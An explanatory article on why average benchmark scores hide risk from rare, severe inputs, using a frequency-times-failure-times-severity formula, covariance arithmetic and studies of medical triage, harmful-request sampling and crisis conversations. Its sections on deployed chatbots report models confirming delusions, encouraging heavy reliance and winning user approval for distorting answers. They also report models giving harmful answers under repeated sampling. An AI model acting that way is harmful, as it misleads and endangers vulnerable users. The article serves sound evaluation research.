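# When rare inputs carry most of the risk in model evaluation

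## Frequency, failure rate and severity: the parts of a risk estimate

Model evaluation means testing an AI model to learn what it can do and how it tends to behave. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the standard tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or requests with a rule for scoring the responses. The evaluator runs the model on every item, scores each response and reports the average. On a knowledge test, the average is the share of questions the model got right. On a safety test, it is usually the share of harmful requests the model refused, or the share on which it misbehaved. The average is a poor guide to how much harm a model will do in use because it counts every item equally, while users send some requests more often than others and some failures do more harm than others.

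Average accuracy can mean two things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without the data showing a clear difference in generalized accuracy. Neither figure accounts for what people send to a deployed model, since the wider population is defined by similarity to the benchmark's questions. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that every question contributes equally to the score, and that the resulting mix may not match the one the evaluator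 cares about. In a set of 500 questions, each counts for 1/500 of the score, whether users send such a request a million times a day or once a year.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and that judging risk means looking at real deployments, their users and the consequences. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

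### The risk formula

Most definitions of risk have two ingredients. The European Commission's text of Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Engineers often multiply the two: TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* gives the expected damage of an event as its probability times the damage it does, in euros per year for example. For a language model it helps to split the probability in two, because a harmful event needs a user to send something and the model to respond badly. The expected harm per input is then

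**R = Σ p(x) · f(x) · s(x)**

where the sum runs over all inputs x.

The frequency p(x) is the share of all inputs that are x. The company running the model can calculate it from its logs, while outsiders have to rely on public collections of conversations. The failure rate f(x) is the share of the model's responses to x that show the undesired behaviour. Anyone who can query the model can estimate it with a grader, which is a person or another model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. The severity s(x) is the average harm a failure on x causes, on a scale where twice the number means twice the harm. It depends on what happens after the response, so neither the logs nor the test results contain it, and estimates have to come from court awards, injury statistics or clinicians' judgement.

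Suppose one message in 10,000 contains a certain request, the model fails on 2% of those messages, and each failure causes 50 units of harm. Averaged over all messages, that request adds 0.0001 × 0.02 × 50 = 0.0001 units of harm per message, or 100 units per million messages.

Nobody can list every possible message, so in practice the sum runs over groups of inputs, called strata, multiplying each stratum's frequency by its average failure rate and average severity. This underestimates the risk if failure rate and severity rise together within a stratum, as when a model fails mainly on the few most severe requests.

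Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and arrived at much the same formula: benchmark failure rate times prevalence times severity. Benchmarks supply only the failure rate. To see the effect of prevalence, the reviewers took four categories of harmful request and multiplied the share of each that the model Claude 3 Haiku did not refuse by how often that category appears in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

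| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused queries per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | about 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | about 70 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | about 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | about 11,500 |

(These values are from the paper's appendix; a table in the main text swaps the refusal rates and results of the last two rows.) Between the top and bottom rows, the failure rates differ by a factor of nine and the estimated number of failures by a factor of about a thousand. The estimate is rough because WildChat's users are not a random sample of any population, and the benchmark's prompts may be harder or easier to refuse than the ones people really write. It also leaves out severity. For self-harm to contribute more to R than sexual content, one self-harm failure would have to do about a thousand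 times as much harm as one sexual content failure, and we can't tell from refusal rates whether it does.

Of the three factors, benchmarks handle severity worst. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed report only pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use. The scales are often rankings from 1 to 5, in which a 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 2. For a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, the same team had experts convert a clinical scale of 0, 1, 2 and 3 into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. These weights treat the top level as ten times as serious as the lowest non-zero level, whereas the original scores would have treated it as three times as serious.

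Their fullest example estimates what copyright violations might cost a medium-sized platform each year. Such a platform might handle 3.65 million queries a year. About 1% of WildChat queries contain a known jailbreak pattern, which is wording meant to get around a model's safeguards, and GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of copyright requests wrapped in jailbreaks. Comparing US copyright lawsuits with takedown notices suggests that roughly 0.2% of alleged infringements reach a court, where a typical award of statutory damages is $31,591. Multiplying these figures gives about $14,000 a year, or $10,000 if each is first rounded to a power of ten.

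The prevalence figure is a placeholder, since nobody knows what share of jailbreaks concern copyright. The severity figure of $31,591 is the middle of the awards on a logarithmic scale, so it describes a typical award, but an expected value requires the mean. An award two standard deviations above the middle on that scale is $2.9 million. If awards follow a log-normal curve with that spread, the mean is about $400,000 and the expected liability is nearly $180,000 a year. Almost all of the increase over the estimate based on $31,591 comes from a small number of very large awards.

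### Three meanings of "rare"

A rare input is one that users seldom send. Even if the model fails on it every time, a test that doesn't include it will miss the problem.

A rare response is one that the model seldom produces, even to an input that arrives often. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a thousand refusals and then a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much a single try can miss by sending 313 plainly harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, using the most likely next word at every step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the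 most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

A rare event may also require both an unusual input and an unusual response. If one message in a thousand makes a certain request and the model fails on one in a thousand of those, the failure occurs once per million messages. An evaluator who samples real traffic will need about a million responses to see it once, but one who already has the request needs only about a thousand. Other combinations produce the same overall rate but require different tests. If the request is one in a million and the model always fails on it, a single try is enough once the evaluator has the request. If every request has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, selecting particular requests won't help, and the evaluator has to sample about a million responses or find a more efficient method.

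### The arithmetic of scale

A failure that occurs once in a million responses happens about 1,000 times a day in a deployment that handles a billion messages a day. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Test sets typically hold only hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

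The chance of seeing at least one failure follows from a short argument. If each response fails with probability ε, it is fine with probability 1 − ε. If the responses are independent, all n of them are fine with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. So the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million:

| Responses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
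| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically certain |

A test of a thousand prompts will therefore almost certainly find no failures, whether or not the flaw exists. In the third row, the expected number of failures is one, but a million responses will still contain none more than a third of the time. When the inputs differ, each has its own failure probability εᵢ, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − εᵢ).

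The same formula applies to the grader's mistakes. If each prompt is tried 10,000 times, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag 63% of safe prompts at least once. Such errors could explain some of the rise that Angell and colleagues measured.

Independence is also an assumption. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats each response as a separate trial to turn failure rates into expected numbers of incidents, and warns that real responses may be correlated, for instance because of shared server conditions. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of failures, which is volume times probability, but it can change the chance of at least one. If one-in-a-million failures always came in bursts of a hundred, a million responses would still contain one failure on average, but the chance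 of seeing any would be about 1%, compared with 63% if failures were independent.

### When an average is enough

R is an expected value, so it treats a thousand small harms as equal to one harm a thousand times as large. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two engineers writing about nuclear and other industrial hazards, objected to this in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They called "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a likely small accident with an unlikely disaster. They preferred a full list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequence, from which an analyst can draw a curve showing how likely damage is to exceed any given level. R is the mean of the distribution that this curve describes. In the copyright example, the unrounded figures imply 0.44 paid claims a year, so the platform would pay nothing in about two years out of three,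 and its actual bill would not match the expected one in any year.

How much a rare failure matters depends on whether anyone can recover from it. *Low Stakes Alignment* (Paul Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In such a situation, the model may handle a new kind of input badly for a while, but the developer retrains it on the new cases before the failures do much harm.

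Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that any one output can change the total value of the outcome, assuming the system behaves well afterwards, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before retraining corrects it. The aim is for total performance over T decisions to fall short of a well-aligned model's by at most a constant times ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision would shrink towards zero as T grows. The product ρk is the most damage the system can do before it is corrected, and the bound is useful only if that damage is small compared with everything at stake. Mathematicians can prove such bounds for simple learning problems with convex (bowl-shaped) losses, but Christiano offers only a plausibility argument for neural networks.

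Low-stakes settings can still be harmful. Christiano describes a world where safeguards allow only slow change, but things still go wrong through many small steps because nobody understands what the AI systems are doing. An average would capture that harm only if the grader could recognise each step as harmful.

An average is enough when each failure does little harm and someone notices in time to fix the model, as with bad recipes or wrong dates. It must be weighted by real frequency and severity, which an ordinary benchmark score is not. An average is not enough when a model could help someone release a pathogen, because no amount of later good behaviour makes up for that harm. Christiano treats such cases as the other half of the alignment problem, "handling catastrophes", and says he does not quite know how to formulate it.

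For a harm of that kind, one can still put an enormous s(x) into the formula, but the result is a huge number multiplied by a tiny and poorly known one. It is more useful to estimate the chance that the failure happens at least once during the whole deployment. At a billion messages a day, a failure with a probability of one in a trillion per message has about a 31% chance of occurring within a year. At one in a hundred billion, the chance is 97%. In both cases, a test of a few thousand prompts would almost certainly show no failures.

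## How an average score can hide most of the risk

A test can mislead even when it finds many failures. Two models may fail equally often, but if one fails mostly on trivial requests and the other mostly on dangerous ones, the other model is much riskier. A little algebra separates this problem from the other ways an average score can mislead.

### The covariance identity

Let E[…] stand for an average over everything users send, with each input counted as often as it arrives. The risk formula then becomes R = E[f·s], the average of failure rate times severity. The covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. For failure rate and severity it is

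Cov(f, s) = E[(f − E[f]) · (s − E[s])] = E[f·s] − E[f]·E[s]

Since E[f·s] is R, rearranging gives

**R = E[f]·E[s] + Cov(f, s)**

If a model's failures were uncorrelated with severity, its risk would be E[f]·E[s]. The actual risk is this product plus the covariance of f and s, which is positive if the model fails more often where failure does more harm and negative if it fails less often there.

An average score can differ from R in three ways. One is that the test inputs come from the wrong distribution, which can make the score a poor estimate even of E[f]. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy for six models at triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care). Half of its 50 written cases called for immediate emergency care. A system that sent every patient to the emergency department would have been right on half of them, but would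 do far worse in a service where most questions are routine. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an analysis that found the opposite problem in standard medical benchmarks, with too few of the questions patients themselves ask.

Another error is leaving out the severity weight, E[s]. This doesn't change which of two models looks safer in the same deployment, as long as a given failure does the same harm whichever model makes it. But it matters when deciding whether either model is safe enough, since a 2% failure rate is more serious for a medical assistant than for a recipe assistant. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had physicians rate 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases based on real consultations between doctors and specialists, and then counted the cases in which a system's advice could lead to severe harm. The share ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language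 models and four clinical tools, even though language models have largely mastered the traditional tests of medical knowledge.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing diagnostic test. An evaluator who only checks whether the statements in a response are true would not catch them. The figures describe potential harm to a patient whose doctor treats the advice as complete, and the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the response implied it without stating it. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) found that models with matched accuracy differ in how severe their errors are, so the harm done by a failure can also depend on which model makes it.

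The remaining error is to ignore the covariance between failure and severity. An evaluator who sampled real traffic perfectly and knew the average severity exactly could still rank two models in the wrong order.

### Two models on the same traffic

Suppose 99.9% of a chatbot's inputs are routine and have a severity of 1. The other 0.1% are crisis inputs, such as messages from people in immediate danger, and have a severity of 5,000. The average severity is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 5,000, or about 6. Model A fails on 2% of both kinds. Model B fails on 1% of routine inputs and 20% of crisis inputs.

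| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on real traffic | 98.0% | 98.98% |
| Harm per input from routine inputs | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Harm per input from crisis inputs | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Risk R | 0.12 | 1.01 |
| Part of R from E[f]·E[s] | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Part of R from Cov(f, s) | 0 | 0.95 |

Model B is more accurate but has about 8.4 times the risk. With only two groups, the covariance between failure rate and severity is the product of the groups' shares, the difference in their failure rates and the difference in their severities. For Model B, that is 0.999 × 0.001 × 0.19 × 4,999, or 0.95, which is 94% of its risk.

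Crisis inputs also cause about 83% of A's risk, even though A's covariance is zero. A zero covariance means that multiplying the average failure rate by the average severity gives the correct risk, not that rare inputs are unimportant.

The severity of 5,000 is invented, but the ranking doesn't depend on its exact value. Per million inputs, B makes 9,990 fewer routine failures than A and 180 more crisis failures. B is therefore riskier whenever one crisis failure does more harm than 9,990/180, or about 56, routine ones. An evaluator can tell that A is safer without knowing whether a crisis failure is 1,000 or 10,000 times as bad as a routine one.

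A test that samples inputs at their natural frequency would probably miss the problem. A thousand inputs sampled from this traffic include one crisis input on average, and 37% of such samples include none. Model A would fail about 20 times and model B about 10 times. In 82% of these tests, B would not fail on any crisis input, so the evaluator would see only that B makes half as many mistakes as A. The evaluator would have to sample 100,000 inputs to collect about 100 crisis inputs.

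A test with an unrealistically high share of crisis inputs can rank the models correctly. If half the items were crisis inputs, A would still fail 2% of the time and B would fail 10.5% of the time. The plain average puts them in the right order whenever crisis inputs make up more than about 5.3% of the items. It shows the full 8.4-fold difference only when each group's share of the test is proportional to its frequency times its severity, which here means 83% crisis inputs. The share of dangerous items in a safety benchmark can therefore decide which model scores better, even if its makers chose that share for convenience.

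### When rare cases dominate

Severe events are usually rarer than mild ones, but they can still do more harm in total if their frequency falls more slowly than their severity rises. In the two-group example, crisis inputs are 999 times rarer than routine ones and 5,000 times as severe, so at equal failure rates they cause about five times as much harm. If they were 50,000 times rarer, they would cause a tenth as much harm as routine inputs.

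For a continuous range of severities, a standard reference case is the power law. Suppose harmful events of severity s or more occur at a rate of k·s^(−a), where k is a constant and a is the tail index. A small tail index means that the rate falls slowly as severity rises. To get the harm from events with severities between s and 10s, multiply each severity by the rate at which it occurs and integrate over the band:

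harm between s and 10s = k · a · (10^(1−a) − 1) / (1 − a) · s^(1−a)

When a is 1, the formula becomes k times the natural logarithm of 10, which doesn't depend on s, so every tenfold band of severity contributes the same harm. For any a, events in the next band up are 10^a times rarer and each does ten times as much harm, so the band's total harm is 10^(1−a) times as large. Rare, severe events therefore dominate the total when a is below 1, and common, mild events dominate when a is above 1.

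Robin Hanson's *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007) collects estimates of this exponent for several kinds of disaster. The table applies three of these estimates to severities from 1 to a million, divided into six tenfold bands.

| Tail index a | Estimated for | Events in the next band up | Harm in the next band up | Share of all harm in the top band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
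| 0.41 | Deaths in wars | 0.39 times as many | 3.9 times as much | 74% |
| 1 | Energy of earthquakes | 0.1 times as many | The same | 17% |
| 1.4 | Deaths in terrorist attacks | 0.04 times as many | 0.4 times as much | 0.6% |

Severe events are rarer than mild ones in every row, but the top band's share of the harm ranges from under 1% to three quarters. The tail index also depends on how severity is measured. Earthquakes have an index of about 1 by energy released but 0.41 by deaths or money lost, because the largest do damage out of proportion to their energy. Likewise, scores for how shocking a chatbot's responses look could have a different tail index from the harm those responses cause.

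Hanson warns that an exponent holds only over the range of severities in the data, and that researchers dispute whether power laws fit better than alternatives such as the log-normal curve. None of these exponents carries over to language models. If the index is below 1, the total also depends heavily on the size of the largest possible harm, which ordinary samples can't reveal. Statistics such as conditional value at risk, the mean harm in a chosen share of the worst cases (such as the worst 1%), describe the high-harm end of the distribution more directly.

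The power law here describes harmful events rather than inputs, so its index depends partly on how the model's failure rate changes with severity. Suppose inputs of severity s or more arrive at a rate proportional to s^(−1.2). If the failure rate is the same at every severity, harmful events also have an index of 1.2, and mild events account for most of the risk. If the failure rate is proportional to s^0.3, it doubles with each tenfold rise in severity, the index for harmful events drops to 0.9, and severe events account for most of the risk. The failure rate can't exceed 100%, but starting from 1% it could grow this way over a millionfold range of severity. A fairly gentle rise in failure rate with severity can therefore shift most of the risk from common cases to rare ones.

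### Uneven failure in real models

The covariance can be large only if a model's failure rate varies between inputs, as it does even for the strongest models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) presents 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers gave each question to 18 models six times, then calculated the chance that a single response is right and the chance that 16 responses, four to each variant in a family, are all right. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single responses but averaged only 86% when all 16 had to be right.

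Some of that drop is expected because all 16 tries must be right. If the five models had failed independently and equally often on every question, they would have got all 16 right only about 60% of the time. They did better because their failures were concentrated on certain questions. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time, and nearly all its errors came from about 2% of the questions, which it got wrong almost every time. A model that failed at random on one response in 45 would have the same average, but a user could often fix its mistakes by asking again. Errors of visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models.

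Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had got wrong, so their figures are not failure rates for everyday use. The exam also doesn't measure severity, so it shows that failures concentrate on particular inputs, but not that those inputs are the harmful ones.

A test of medical triage gives more direct evidence on severity. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 written cases in 16 versions each. Half of the cases had a single correct level of urgency. On these, the tool was right 93% of the time when the patient should see a doctor within weeks, 77% when the patient should see one within 24 to 48 hours, and 48% when the patient needed emergency care. It was right only 35% of the time when the patient could stay at home, but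 those errors meant only recommending unnecessary appointments. In the emergencies, every error meant advising the patient to wait a day or two.

The same data show a pattern similar to that of models A and B. When the researchers added laboratory results and vital signs to the descriptions, overall accuracy rose from 55% to 78%, but correct responses on emergencies fell from 17 to 14 out of 32. A drop that small could easily be chance, but there was no sign of improvement on emergencies, where errors do the most harm, despite the large gain in the average.

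The 52% failure rate for emergencies comes from only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke, the tool never understated the urgency. Pooling the two sets would lower the failure rate to 17%. The researchers did not choose the conditions in proportion to how often users ask about them, so neither figure estimates how often the tool fails in real emergencies.

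Failure rates can also vary with severity within a single category. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested several descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts and found that the tool's crisis banner appeared more reliably for patients who had not identified a method than for those who had. An evaluator who calculated a single failure rate for all these cases would miss this difference.

The covariance isn't always positive. In the urology test, the models generally recognised emergencies and made more of their mistakes on cases suited to a routine appointment or home observation. Such cautious errors lower accuracy more than they raise risk. In the earlier example, a third model that failed on 3% of routine inputs and 0.1% of crisis inputs would have the worst accuracy of the three, 97.0%, but a risk of 0.035, less than a third of A's.

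### Benchmarks as evidence for deployment

Someone choosing a model from published scores would have trouble spotting these patterns. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines 26 popular benchmarks and lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead someone making a real-world decision, along with 196 countermeasures. Its scoring system, BenchRisk, gives each problem a severity between 0 and 1 and assumes the problem will occur unless the benchmark's makers have addressed it. Each countermeasure earns points according to how much it reduces the problem's likelihood or severity. Each benchmark receives a score from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions.

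Comprehensiveness, or how well a benchmark covers the uses it is meant to inform, was among the weakest dimensions. No benchmark scored above 59 on it, and the makers of 16 benchmarks had done nothing about a task definition too broad for any test to cover. Consistency was among the strongest dimensions, largely because many benchmarks contain enough prompts to keep random variation in the score small. Many benchmarks therefore give a fairly stable average over inputs that may not match the user's own. Adding more prompts of the same kind would make the average more stable but would not make the inputs more like the user's.

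The BenchRisk scores are expert judgements. When five members of the BenchRisk team separately scored one benchmark, their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.53 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the team had also helped create three of the benchmarks, including the one with the highest overall score.

### When the average ranks models correctly

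The difference in risk between two models is the sum, over all inputs, of frequency times severity times the difference in their failure rates. If one model fails less often on every kind of input, it has the lower risk whatever the frequencies and severities are, and any average will rank it first. Different weightings of the inputs can rank the models differently only if each model fails less often than the other on some kind of input.

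Models often keep the same order across different kinds of input. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots on 150 questions about breathing problems, 50 each of low, moderate and high risk. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically acceptable responses to 88% of all questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81% and Grok 4.1 to 74%. On the high-risk questions, they recommended too little urgency in 8%, 16% and 22% of cases, so choosing the model with the best overall average would also have meant choosing the safest one on those questions. But averaging over the whole test makes all three look safer than they are, because the rates of this error fall to 5%, 9% and 13%. The gap between the two best chatbots on the high-risk questions is only four responses.

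In *Humanity's First Exam*, too, the 18 models rank in almost the same order by single responses as by consistency, with only two neighbouring pairs swapped. But the gaps are much larger when measured by consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single responses and by 29.4 when all 16 responses must be right. However, rankings on harmful requests can change when evaluators sample each prompt many times instead of once.

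Older research on image recognition found similar stability when the input distribution changes. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) showed that accuracy on familiar kinds of images strongly predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones across a wide range of models, although the link was weaker for some datasets, including one of tissue samples. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) showed that the link can reverse when models are trained on data with many wrong labels, so that models with higher accuracy on the original distribution have lower accuracy on a new one. Stopping the training before a model had fitted all the wrong labels prevented the reversal. Both papers measured accuracy without weighting errors by severity, so they support using an average when the mix of inputs changes, but not when some failures do thousands of times more harm than others.

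If each of two models is better at something, the average score still ranks them correctly unless the model with fewer failures has a covariance between failure and severity high enough to cancel its advantage. Model B's lower failure rate, multiplied by the average severity, reduces harm by 0.06 units per input, but its covariance adds 0.95 units, about 16 times as much.

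## Rarity and severity in the use of deployed language models

In the comparison of models A and B, crisis inputs made up a hypothetical 0.1% of traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives estimates of a similar size for ChatGPT.

### Crisis messages in ChatGPT

| Signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
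| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide risk | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

One column gives the share of users and the other gives the share of messages. Someone who shows signs of mania in only one message that week still counts as one user, but adds only one message to the share of messages. For suicide risk, the definitions also differ, because the figure for messages includes implicit signs and thoughts without a plan. Dividing one figure by the other therefore wouldn't show how many such messages a person sends. The categories overlap, so adding up the rows would count some people twice.

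If 0.05% of 2.5 billion daily messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, that is 1.25 million messages a day. Yet a random sample of 1,000 messages would include none of them about 61% of the time, and would include no signs of psychosis or mania about 90% of the time. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly, partly because a system that catches enough of these rare conversations also raises false alarms.

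In the risk formula, these figures estimate the frequency p(x) of a few kinds of high-stakes input. They support the claim that such inputs are rare. But most rare messages, such as a question about a village bus timetable, are probably harmless, so an evaluator can't find the dangerous inputs just by looking for unusual ones.

OpenAI also tested how the model responds in each of the three areas. Each test had more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and an automatic grader checked whether the responses met OpenAI's standards. The table shows the share of responses that did not meet them for the previous and updated versions of GPT-5, next to OpenAI's estimate of the improvement in real traffic.

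| Area | Previous version, test | Updated version, test | Reduction on the test | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | 80% |

OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to draw bad responses, and made the tests hard enough that its models would not score close to 100%. The 8% is therefore not the model's failure rate on real messages from people with signs of psychosis, and OpenAI says that the error rates do not represent average traffic. In two of the three areas, the relative improvement on the test was also clearly larger than the estimated improvement in use.

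For real traffic, OpenAI reported a 65% reduction in failures but not the failure rate before or after, so the rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The public therefore knows roughly how often these messages arrive and that the model now handles them better, but not how often it still fails. Hard tests are still useful for comparing versions and studying failures, because 1,000 difficult conversations at an 8% failure rate yield about 80 examples to examine.

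### Mild and severe cases in Claude conversations

OpenAI's figures measure how common certain situations are, but not how bad each one is. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, comes closer to measuring frequency and severity in the same traffic. The researchers looked for conversations that could disempower users by leaving them with less accurate beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that go against their values. A transcript seldom shows whether any of this happened, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for it.

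The study used 1,499,397 randomly sampled conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs ("reality distortion"), the model might fail to correct a mistaken statistic in a mild case and confirm a delusion in a severe one. For actions, a user might ask "should I send this now?" in a mild case and hand over many decisions in several areas of life in a severe one.

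Anthropic's summary of the study gives the rates at each level. If mild cases occur once in 60 conversations and severe ones once in 1,300, there are about 22 mild cases for every severe one. Severe cases then do more total harm than mild ones only if each is, on average, more than about 22 times as harmful.

| Kind of distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe | How many times worse than mild a severe case must be to outweigh mild cases | The same, to outweigh mild and moderate cases together |
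|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 22 | 48 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 30 | 80 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 128 | 393 |

In the last column, a moderate case counts as five times as harmful as a mild one. A larger ratio would raise the thresholds further.

For beliefs, the first threshold seems easy to pass. Confirming someone's belief that their husband is poisoning them, one of the study's examples of a severe case, is plausibly more than 22 times as harmful as leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected. It is much harder to say whether a user who relies on Claude for most decisions suffers 128 times as much harm as one who asks it whether to send a message.

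The levels are also a poor substitute for s(x), the harm done by a failure. In one of the rating guide's examples of moderate reality distortion, the model approves of a stage 3 cancer patient's plan to replace chemotherapy with coffee enemas and vitamin C. That could kill the patient, yet it ranks below a conversation in which the model endorses a scheme for predicting the price of Bitcoin from the phases of the moon. The ratings depend partly on the stakes, but also on how confidently the model agrees, how often it does so and whether the user pushes back. For value judgements, the guide's examples go from mild to severe as a user goes from asking three times whether they are a good person to asking more than 40 times, so the levels partly reflect repetition.

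Measurement errors also affect the thresholds. Across 350 ratings from 50 conversations, Opus 4.5's rating matched a human's 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The first screening step lost more mild cases than severe ones, which suggests that the table undercounts mild cases and that the true thresholds are higher.

Some conversations contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Sharma and colleagues found users who appeared to have acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations, and users who regretted actions they had taken on Claude's advice in 0.018%. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers treat these rates as lower bounds, since a person who regrets a decision may never return to the chat to say so. They looked for such signs only in moderate and severe cases, so there is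 no comparable figure for mild ones.

Rates also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, and the rate was roughly 5% for both society and culture and health. It was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. The riskier topics were less common, each making up less than 8% of conversations. A topic with a tenth of software's traffic produces more cases than software if its rate is more than ten times as high.

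The study's results on vulnerable users bear most directly on the covariance between failure rate and severity. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and the more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation had moderate or severe potential for distortion. If a given distortion also harms a person in crisis more, failures are concentrated where they do the most harm. But a single model rated both vulnerability and distortion from the same transcript, so a misreading could affect both ratings and exaggerate the link. Vulnerable users may also ask for validation more often, in which case some of the difference comes from their requests rather than from how the deployed model treats a given request.

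In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This matters for any attempt to find failures through complaints. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an approach at OpenAI in which a reasoning model searches users' responses for signs of unexpected misbehaviour. It can catch problems no tester thought of, but is likely to have more trouble with failures that users enjoy.

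### Failure rates on rare inputs

Severe inputs can be rare without being hard for the model. Whether models fail more often on rare inputs depends on what is rare about them.

The clearest evidence concerns facts. Language models learn from text in which a few subjects appear constantly and most appear hardly at all. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research on how this pattern leads models to lose or distort uncommon knowledge. In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues showed that models struggle to learn facts from the "long tail" of rarely mentioned subjects. Later models have the same weakness. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that when Llama 3.1 70B wrote short biographies, a substantially smaller share of its claims was correct for rarely mentioned people than for frequently mentioned ones.

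Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. They wrote a question in both Arabic and English about each of 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. They then put every question eight times to each of five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. A fact counted as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the responses were correct. Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown.

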